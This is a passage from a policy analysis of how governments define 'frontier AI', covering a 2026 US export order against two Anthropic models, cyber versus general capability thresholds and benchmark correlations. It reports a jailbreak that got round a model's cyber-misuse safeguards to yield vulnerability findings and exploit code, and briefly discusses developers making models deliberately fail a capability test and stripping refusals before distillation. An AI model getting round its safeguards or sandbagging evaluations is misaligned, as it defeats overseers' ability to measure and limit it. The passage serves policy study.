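Loose wording also causes trouble in advice about products an organisation uses itself. The Australian guide asks boards to consider whether their AI suppliers are under foreign ownership, control or influence. Suppose an Australian bank runs Kimi K3, developed by a Chinese company, on its own servers to summarise documents. The model reasons and writes code, so it fits the guide's description. But it may not fit the announcement's "most advanced generation", and it isn't among the announcement's examples (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). Those examples are product families, so it's also unclear whether a small or old version of Claude counts. A careful bank would check Kimi K3's origin anyway, but a bank that checked only its list of frontier AI suppliers could miss it.

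Lawyers have also had to guess which models the guidance covers. In *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector*, the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault tells clients that the Cyber Centre's guide almost certainly covers Mythos and GPT-5.6, and "perhaps even some open weight models" such as Kimi K3. The firm also mistakenly attributes the guide to OSFI. The error matters to banks because OSFI supervises them, while the Cyber Centre only advises them.

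Government departments "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models", according to the Australian advisory, as reported in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. New Zealand's version makes the same point. This is useful advice for a department tempted to buy an expensive model before repairing its old systems. But the advisory defines frontier AI as the most advanced models available, so "the most advanced frontier AI models" must be a smaller group within it. A department with an ordinary AI office assistant therefore can't tell whether it already uses frontier AI.

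McCarthy Tétrault also warns against managing only the risks of the newest models. A bank that did so would neglect an older model that its staff still used every day.

OSFI's next bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), largely avoids this problem. It covers AI that creates content and AI that acts with some independence, whether or not it is at the frontier. It recommends giving each AI agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and requiring approval for risky actions. A bank needs these controls even for a mediocre agent, which can do a lot of damage if it has access to the payment system.

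The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* notes that regulators usually leave readers to work out which company's product they mean. OSFI, the Canadian regulator, named Mythos in an email on 29 April to technology, security and risk chiefs at banks and insurers. A named example can help in advice about attackers, because recipients then know of at least one model to prepare for, but OSFI's example left unclear whether a slightly weaker model also deserved their attention.

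Agencies could remove most of the remaining doubt without setting a threshold. They could state that their general advice assumes attackers may use any model, including open-weight ones, as the Australian update of 30 April nearly does. They could also recommend that simulated attacks use a model that has recently completed a published cyber range in at least half its runs, and update this recommendation every few months. A bank without access to such a model would then know that its own test had probably underestimated the danger.

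## Rules that name models or companies instead of defining a class

A government can also name a specific model or company instead of defining frontier AI. Canada's banking supervisor named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took the same approach in a binding order, which took two Anthropic models off the market for more than two weeks.

### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

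Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm that Friday as an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control agency, uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. They take effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule requires (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

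Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access either model in the United States or abroad. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The letter would apply until BIS revised or withdrew it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

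The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but officials gave reasons to journalists. One told Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had got around the safeguards. The official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down for perhaps a few weeks while the government strengthened its own defences (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Concern about Chinese access to Mythos may have been another motive, according to Semafor's *White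 House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, though it was unclear which organisation had got access, or how.

Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other laboratories could repeat the test.

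Which models officials needed to cover depended on the danger they had in mind. If they were worried about what Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests, a consistent rule would also have covered those eight models. If they feared that a jailbreak would give the public the full abilities of Mythos 5, it made sense to single out Fable 5. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, seemed to have the second danger in mind when he said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replies that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. But it also expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities, so the government's fear was not absurd. The letter named the models without giving a criterion, so other developers could not tell which danger had prompted it.

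### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the order covered every foreign national, including Canadians, and the law firm calls that scope unprecedented.

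It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, but not the model's weights. BIS treated remote use of software as outside export law in opinions it published in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

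Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, training their own model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. It points out that giving a foreign national inside the United States the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs doesn't count as an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

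On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

### How the order ended

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organisations listed in an annex to his letter. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could name its recipients.

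Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days, which The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* rounds up to three weeks.

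Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities.

Anthropic also promised the government computing power for tests and earlier access to important new models. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it leaves the attacker, and how easily others can learn it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A government that used such a scale could at least explain why it had acted against one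 model and not another.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices requested, but did not order, that OpenAI release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

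A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials were thus using a named model as an informal threshold, without specifying which test they meant or how close a model had to come. OpenAI reports in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the largest version was competitive with the earlier Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while writing about a third as much text. In OpenAI's tests on two web browsers, however, it found flaws but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. Whether GPT-5.6 was "Mythos-like" could therefore depend on the test.

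The limited release began on 26 June. OpenAI says it shared the partners' names with the government, while The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer. CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre, tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July.

Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI needed permission. The company said the government had given it a green light, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had made many changes during the talks but did not describe them (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026)). A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*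 (2026)).

No law required OpenAI to wait, as the official said, but the request came less than two weeks after Commerce had forced the company's main competitor to withdraw two products. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409 (S&P Global (2026)). OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

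### Controls with published figures

Export controls more often cover every product that exceeds a published threshold. American encryption rules, for example, apply to many products whose manufacturers chose symmetric keys (secret numbers that both lock and unlock data) longer than 56 bits.

Under the AI chip rules that Commerce issued in October 2023, a manufacturer multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. One of the thresholds is 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992 and the rules cover it. A manufacturer can calculate a chip's score from the design, before making any.

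Manufacturers can also design products to stay just outside the rules. Nvidia sold China the H20, which scores about 2,400 and avoided the published thresholds. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 anyway.

Officials have also used a letter as a first step towards a general rule. In August 2022 they told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and the newer H100 to China. The letter stopped the sales quickly. Six weeks later they published thresholds that applied to every chip maker, so competitors could tell which of their own chips needed a licence.

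In January 2025 the Biden administration applied the same approach to AI models. Its export rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, so a developer could tell from its own count of training compute whether a model met the threshold. The rule did not restrict use of the model, so customers in another country could still have used it over the internet even if the company needed a licence to send the weights to a data centre there. The rule would not have covered Lantern, the hypothetical model specialised in software flaws, because it took only 5 × 10^24 operations to train.

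The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, saying it stifled American innovation. The withdrawal removed the planned entry for model weights from the list of controlled items, so a year later Commerce had no general rule on model weights to apply to Mythos 5.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could now identify the technical characteristics of concern and publish them in a holding category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know what concerns the government. For cyber skill, BIS would have to publish a test as well as a numerical threshold.

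### The White House accord

A government can also name companies without specifying which of their models are covered. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord needs no model threshold because it applies to the companies that signed it. A company that breaks its promises risks embarrassment and a worse relationship with the White House, but no legal penalty.

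The White House set up an AI task force, which adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 3 December its chairs and the companies agreed deadlines for four goals of the accord (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By then it is also to announce a timetable for technical controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement at length and adds that these controls are to cover areas including cyber security and biosecurity.

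The other two deadlines fall on 31 January 2027. By then the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls. CNA reports that they also "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, a weaker promise than the others.

None of these milestones specifies which models an auditor must examine. Meta and Google each have many models, from small ones for phones to their most capable, and an auditor can't give all of them the same attention. So each company and its auditor will have to decide which models matter most. Their choices may be more sensible than a statutory rule, but two companies could choose differently and both report that they had complied.

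The list of signatories also leaves out companies with capable models, including Amazon, Microsoft and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3. The forty people who made Lantern would have no commitments under the accord even if Lantern were the best model in the world at finding flaws.

### Speed, notice and equal treatment

Speed is the strongest argument for naming a model. Officials issued the order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 three days after the models' release, whereas an ordinary rule takes months. They didn't have to agree on a benchmark or a threshold. If someone had shown them that Lantern could break into a power grid's software, they could have named it the same day, whatever its training compute, though they would have had to act before its developers published the weights.

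But officials can't name a model they don't know about, so someone has to tell them about the danger. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly did so for Fable 5. A company of forty people may have no such partner.

The government says it did not act on one company's complaint alone. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He also said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, because BIS doesn't need their formal approval for this kind of letter. Skipping that review saves time but removes a chance to catch a mistake.

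When the government imposes controls by letter to one company, other companies get no warning. OpenAI could not tell from the letter which test result would make GPT-5.6 subject to the same controls. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, almost no developer could release a new one, since none can prevent every jailbreak. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, said the government's approach showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reports. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to everyone.

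Officials can also use such letters selectively. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber skills. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the suspicion that it was only punishing Anthropic. OpenAI had discussed its model with officials before release, while Anthropic had refused to pause, which may explain why OpenAI got a request instead of an order. But without a stated criterion, the government can't easily prove that it treated the two companies alike.

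The order also left models with comparable abilities on the market. While Fable 5 was unavailable, an attacker could still use GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, which, according to Anthropic, could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. An American letter to Anthropic has no effect on Kimi K2.7, which is made by a Chinese company.

Even a rule that names a model can leave its coverage unclear. The letter covered the "Claude Mythos 5 Model" and the "Claude Fable 5 Model". Read literally, it would not have covered a slightly retrained Fable 5 that Anthropic released as Fable 6. To treat every close relative as the same model, BIS would have needed to define how similar the models had to be.

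Congress could fix most of these problems and still let officials act quickly. It could allow them to name a model in an emergency, as long as they give the developer reasons, allow an appeal and publish a general criterion by a fixed date. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process, and Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law. In June, a duty to give reasons would have helped from the first evening, when Anthropic had to guess what it was supposed to fix. The deadline for a criterion might not have helped, because the government withdrew its order after 18 days.

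## Whether to define by one domain or by general capability

A government can act within days by naming a particular model, but other developers can't tell from that whether their own models will be covered. They can tell if the government sets a criterion and lets them read it. The criterion in the American order of June 2026 is skill at cyber attack, while Britain's 2023 definition and the EU's AI Act use general capability.

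The choice matters little if the models that are best at hacking are also best at nearly everything else, because both definitions then cover almost the same group. Otherwise, each definition misses models that the other would catch.

### Arguments for a single domain

Governments single out frontier models because they fear particular harms, and a domain-specific threshold is based on the ability that could cause one of those harms. A model that can break into a power company's network is worrying even if it is bad at other tasks, such as writing essays.

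A threshold based on a dangerous capability also exempts models that are capable but pose little danger. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model scored 96 or 97 per cent on three sets of competition mathematics, within 3 percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, CAISI estimated its score at 32 per cent, against 71 for GPT-5.5. A cyber threshold of 50 per cent would exclude DeepSeek's model, while a threshold based on mathematics would include it. But a broad general index would probably exclude it too, since CAISI's own index, which covers five fields, puts the model about eight months behind the leaders.

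Specialist models are a stronger reason to define frontier AI by capability in one domain. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low on its general index despite being very capable in their own field. Lantern, the hypothetical model that is mediocre at most tasks but the best at finding software flaws, is such a model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* mentions a real example, OpenAI's Codex series, which was built for programming, though it describes most current models as attempts to do everything.

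Defining models by one domain also lets a government give the work to the agency that knows the subject, as the June order did with the NSA. But CAISI had previously led the testing of models for national security risks, including cyber risks, and deBlanc-Knowles warns in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* that a parallel process could confuse companies about which agency to work with. A cyber rule also doesn't guarantee that cyber experts will run the work. The same order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that the offices with much of the government's cyber expertise have only a consulting role there.

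### Dangers outside the chosen domain

A cyber threshold does not measure whether a model could help with biological weapons. Theo Bearman, quoted in Rosen and O'Brien, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, wants the government to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research without human help. Otherwise, he argues, officials may not see other dangers before they materialise.

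Models reach expert level in different fields at different times. In tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), models first matched its expert baseline for open-ended questions in chemistry and biology in 2024, but first completed expert-level cyber tasks in 2025. A definition based on expert-level cyber capability would therefore have covered models too late for a government worried about biology. Answering questions as well as an expert is still a long way from making a weapon, so these results don't show how dangerous the models were.

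A government can add more domains to its definition, but each one needs its own test, its own threshold and people who can judge the results. More tests also mean more false alarms. If a government tests four domains and each test wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless models, the tests together will flag about 19 per cent of them at least once (1 − 0.95^4), assuming the mistakes are independent. A list of domains also can't include a danger that nobody has thought of, which was Britain's reason for preferring general capability in 2023.

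Developers might also train a model to do worse in the one domain used to define frontier AI. Few customers would notice a loss of hacking skill, whereas lowering a model's general score would make it worse at everything they pay for. ARI's *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances* mentions a letter to the White House in which the group recommended safeguards against gaming.

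This objection is only partly right, because a model that really loses the skill is less dangerous. The problem is a model that fails the test but regains the skill after a little retraining. Officials with enough access can check for this by retraining the model themselves. The more closely hacking depends on ordinary programming ability, the harder it is for a company to remove one and keep the other.

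### How closely abilities move together

Researchers have measured this for many abilities, usually with a rank correlation. It is 1 if two tests put models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

Epoch AI compared about 15 benchmarks, with at least five models in common between each pair, and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank in one subject is a fairly good guide to its rank in another. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) studied 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and found that all 28 pairs of its eight benchmarks were positively correlated.

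Correlations vary more in other studies. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which the average correlation between tasks was only 0.56. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares Artificial Analysis's widely used general index with other measures across 20 models. The index has a correlation of 0.97 with the same company's coding index and 0.75 with a ranking by users' votes. Forecasting follows general capability less closely. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between a forecasting test and Epoch's general index across 31 models.

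None of these studies gives a separate figure for cyber skill. Coding is the closest field they cover, which suggests that the correlation for cyber skill is fairly high, though perhaps not as high as 0.97.

Even if general capability and capability in one domain are strongly correlated, definitions based on them can cover different models. Suppose there are 100 models, and one government covers the ten best in general capability while another covers the ten best at hacking. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and their rank correlation is 0.73, about five models will be on both lists. At 0.63 the overlap is about four, and at 0.97 it is about eight.

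The published correlations are also probably too high for this purpose. Epoch warns that they rise when a benchmark includes scores for models from many years. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, is worse than Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on almost any test, and a few such pairs raise the correlations between all tests. A regulator mostly has to compare models released within the same year, and their rankings can differ more from test to test.

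### Why scores move together

Epoch suggests two explanations for why models improve at all tasks together. In what it calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them only because rich companies pay for work on each.

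If leading in one skill requires general capability, nobody could build a specialist model like Lantern, because a model that led in finding flaws would also be good at chemistry. If skills can be developed separately, forty people could build Lantern by putting all their effort into one skill. In that case, the two definitions might agree today only because the companies at the frontier all try to improve everything.

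Statistical studies haven't settled the question. Epoch AI found that a single component explains about half the variation in benchmark scores. A weaker second component separated Claude models, which were good at multi-step tasks but worse at mathematics and images, from several OpenAI models. Epoch considers this slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming. The imbalance may be shrinking, since *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

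The *ADELE technical blog* notes that different studies have found one, two or three underlying abilities in AI models. It attributes these differences to the changing selection of models and the narrow range of benchmarks. A government that wrote a fixed relationship between cyber skill and general capability into law would therefore rely on a result that may not hold for next year's models.

AISI leans towards the deep explanation for cyber skill. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), when GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level hacking tasks, the institute suggested that cyber skill might be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The similar scores of two leading general-purpose models from different companies fit that explanation, but they would also fit the contingent one if both companies had worked on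 their models' hacking skills.

### Cyber scores beside general scores

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) allows a more direct comparison. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old, and in cyber capability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Its lag was therefore about two months shorter in cyber than in general capability, a small difference compared with Lantern's.

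The scores below are percentages from the same assessment.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 |
| PortBench (translating software between languages) | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.9 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
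| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 95.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 97.8 |

The four models rank in the same order on PortBench and ExploitBench, as one would expect if hacking is closely related to programming. Their order on the mathematics test is quite different, with Mythos Preview last, but all four score at least 95 per cent, so the test is too easy to rank them. A general index of such tests would put GLM-5.2 level with the leaders, while a definition based on cyber capability would put it far behind. Harder general tests remove most of that disagreement.

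The two cyber tests also put different models first. A threshold of 50 per cent on ExploitBench would cover only Mythos Preview, and one of 70 per cent on CTF-Archive would cover only GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's lead on CTF-Archive is small enough to be chance, but Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is not. A government that chooses cyber as its domain still has to decide which part of it to measure. Meserole (2026), who leads the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that no single benchmark can fully capture a model's cyber capabilities. He recommended combining automated tests with expert-led exercises and studies of how much a model helps people.

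Mythos Preview's hacking skill alarmed governments in April 2026. If the model had been exceptional at hacking and ordinary otherwise, only a domain-specific definition would have covered it. Researchers disagree about how exceptional it was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, and calls the model a major advance in that skill. *How good is Mythos?*, on the blog pointestimate, pooled several sets of cyber tests and put the model only 0.75 months ahead of the existing trend. Meserole also considers it in line with the trend, but one of his main examples is a software engineering test, which is weaker evidence about hacking.

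Writers also disagree about how much Mythos advanced general capability. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz describes an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos moved Claude models from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead, without breaking the trend across companies. Mowshowitz thinks it is fairer to compare Mythos with earlier Claude models, and that it did break their trend. On either view, Mythos was near the front in general capability too, so a general definition would have included the model that prompted the American cyber definition.

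Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, could widen the gap between a model's general capability and its capability in one domain. If the stronger model refuses to help with hacking, the student model gets few examples of it and may learn much more about other subjects. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for that Chinese model's weakness at exploits. A company that removed the refusals from its own model before training a student on that model's answers could produce the opposite result.

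### A fixed line over time

Suppose a government sets a cyber threshold at eight times the best time horizon of the day, meaning that a model must reliably complete tasks eight times as long as the current leader can. Eight is 2 × 2 × 2, so the leader has to double its time horizon three times. In February 2026, AISI estimated one doubling every 4.7 months, which gives

3 × 4.7 = 14.1 months.

A threshold set that month would then exclude every model until about April 2027. At the doubling time of eight months that AISI had estimated in November 2025, models would take two years to reach it.

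AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber skill, so they would reach the threshold after about 18 to 21 months, between August and November 2027. Anyone could then download a model above the threshold and remove its safeguards.

AISI got the lower figure from short hacking challenges, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The higher one comes from a simulated company network, on which GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. In 2025 it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. According to *Import AI 452*, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, a separate study estimated that an earlier model, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind.

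All these dates are extrapolations. AISI says its trend is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above it within about two months. If they began a faster trend, doubling every three months, the leader would reach the line in nine months instead of 14. The open-weight lag could change too, and AISI doesn't claim that the lag predicts whether open models will match those two jumps.

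The lag behind closed models also depends on the success rate used as the threshold. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete UK AISI's simulated network, in April 2026, and Kimi K3 completed it in July, so the lag was about three months for a threshold of one success in ten runs. But Kimi K3 succeeded only once in ten runs, while the best closed models UK AISI and CAISI had tested succeeded six or seven times. For a threshold of half the runs, the lag was still growing because Kimi K3 had not yet reached it.

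### How much time a restriction buys

The 4 to 7 months are the gap between release dates, which *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cautions is not the same as the time an attacker needs to find a good substitute. AISI describes the gap as a window for defenders to prepare, but a foreign intelligence service might lose very little time if it stole a closed model's weights or got access through a front company. A small hospital might need another year after an open-weight release before it could use the model to protect itself.

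The paper recommends that anyone who claims a restriction gains time should name the groups it affects, list the substitutes each could use, and say what protection can be in place by when. Doing this would also help officials set a threshold. For example, they could set it so that water companies would have six months to fix known flaws before models as capable as the restricted ones became freely available. If the companies needed a year, the threshold would have to be lower.

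*Restricting the Model* argues that limits on a single model probably don't gain much time, because a second developer matched Mythos Preview within weeks and a good harness can make a weaker model much more effective. It acknowledges that such limits can delay particular attacks on particular products. A threshold covering every model above a certain skill level would address the first problem, because it would also cover the second developer's model. It would address the harness problem only if officials tested models with the best harness an attacker could get.

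### A line that moves with the leader

A fixed threshold covers more and more models over time. In the example above, the leading developer crosses the threshold at 15 months. If nine others follow at one-month intervals, four developers are over it at 18 months and all ten by two years.

A moving threshold could instead cover any model with at least half the leader's time horizon. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, this would include developers up to 4.7 months behind the leader. It would cover five of the ten developers, however long the government waits. Testers with a limited budget would find this much easier to manage.

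The disadvantage of this rule, as with any moving threshold, is that models leave the category while they are still dangerous. A model that ties for first place at release leaves after 4.7 months. An open-weight model that trails the leader by four months leaves about three weeks after release, and one that trails by five to seven months never enters, even though nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model.

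A threshold that changes over time is a reasonable way to decide which new models to test first, but a poor basis for duties to protect model weights or limit access.

### Keeping a line in place when the tests change

A threshold can stay fixed even if the set of tasks changes. CAISI estimates a capability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task on the same scale, much as Epoch does. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

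Suppose the threshold is 1,000 points, about where Opus 4.6 stood on CAISI's general scale, and officials need a harder task because models have mastered the old ones. Opus 4.6 solves the new task 24 per cent of the time. Its odds of success are 0.24/0.76, or about 0.32, which corresponds to a disadvantage of 200 points. The task's difficulty is therefore about 1,200, and officials can use it to place later models on the same scale without moving the threshold. CAISI also applies the method to cyber skill separately.

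Replacing old tasks with new ones only works if both measure the same ability. If officials replaced CTF-Archive with ExploitBench, Mythos Preview's score would rise relative to GPT-5.5's, although neither model had changed. One or two reference models are also too few in practice. CAISI and AISI had to estimate Kimi K3's cyber score from a single benchmark, and the estimate has a larger margin of error than those for the other models.

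Officials would also have to retest later versions of the same model and decide whether to test internal ones. Joe O'Brien of IAPS points out that companies use their most capable models internally first and sometimes never release them. He wants the NSA's process to include these models. A general definition would miss them too if it applied only at release.

### Combining the two

A government can use training compute to select models and then test only those for dangerous skills, as the EU broadly does. This limits the number of tests, but cyber tests are cheap to run. Running AISI's set of 70 short challenges five times each takes 350 attempts per model, which costs roughly $700 at about $2 an attempt, the price for Opus 4.6. The expensive parts are expert staff, secure facilities and access to models that companies haven't released.

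It would therefore make sense to use a compute filter for unreleased models, which developers would have to report, and to run the cheap tests on every widely used public model, whatever its compute. Those tests would find Lantern soon after its release. If Lantern were an open-weight model, officials could warn defenders but not withdraw it. Biology is harder to screen this way, because measuring how much a model helps novices in a laboratory takes volunteers and months of work.

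Another way to combine the two approaches is to define frontier models by general capability and set duties for each dangerous domain. A company with a leading model would have to test it for several dangers, but would have to restrict access only if a test gave cause for concern. This covers unfamiliar dangers better than a definition based on cyber capability, and burdens harmless models less than a single set of strict duties would.

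The general line then has to be lower than the capability level that worries officials, because a model can be better at hacking than its general score suggests. GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old model overall but a four-month-old one in cyber. A rule that covered only models up to five months behind the leaders would have exempted it from the cyber test, even though its cyber skill was within the limit. The Epoch index has recently risen by almost 3 points every two months, so widening a 5-point margin to 8 would allow for a mismatch of that size, though it would not be nearly enough for Lantern.

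A general index that includes cyber tests can still miss a model that specializes in cyber, because the model's weak results in other domains can offset its lead. This can happen even in CAISI's index, where cyber counts for one fifth of the score.

A definition could count a model as frontier AI if it either came close to the leaders in general capability or crossed a fixed threshold in any named domain, so that weakness elsewhere wouldn't cancel out strength in one domain. Officials could remove the designation from models that qualified on general capability as they aged, since the purpose of that test is to examine new models. Each domain could have its own rule for removal. A cyber designation might lapse once open-weight models had reached the same level and defenders had fixed most of the flaws they could find, while a biological one would stay, since software updates don't protect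 against biological threats. Two tests for frontier status need more testing and explanation than one, and smaller developers would need a public screening test to know whether either applied to them.
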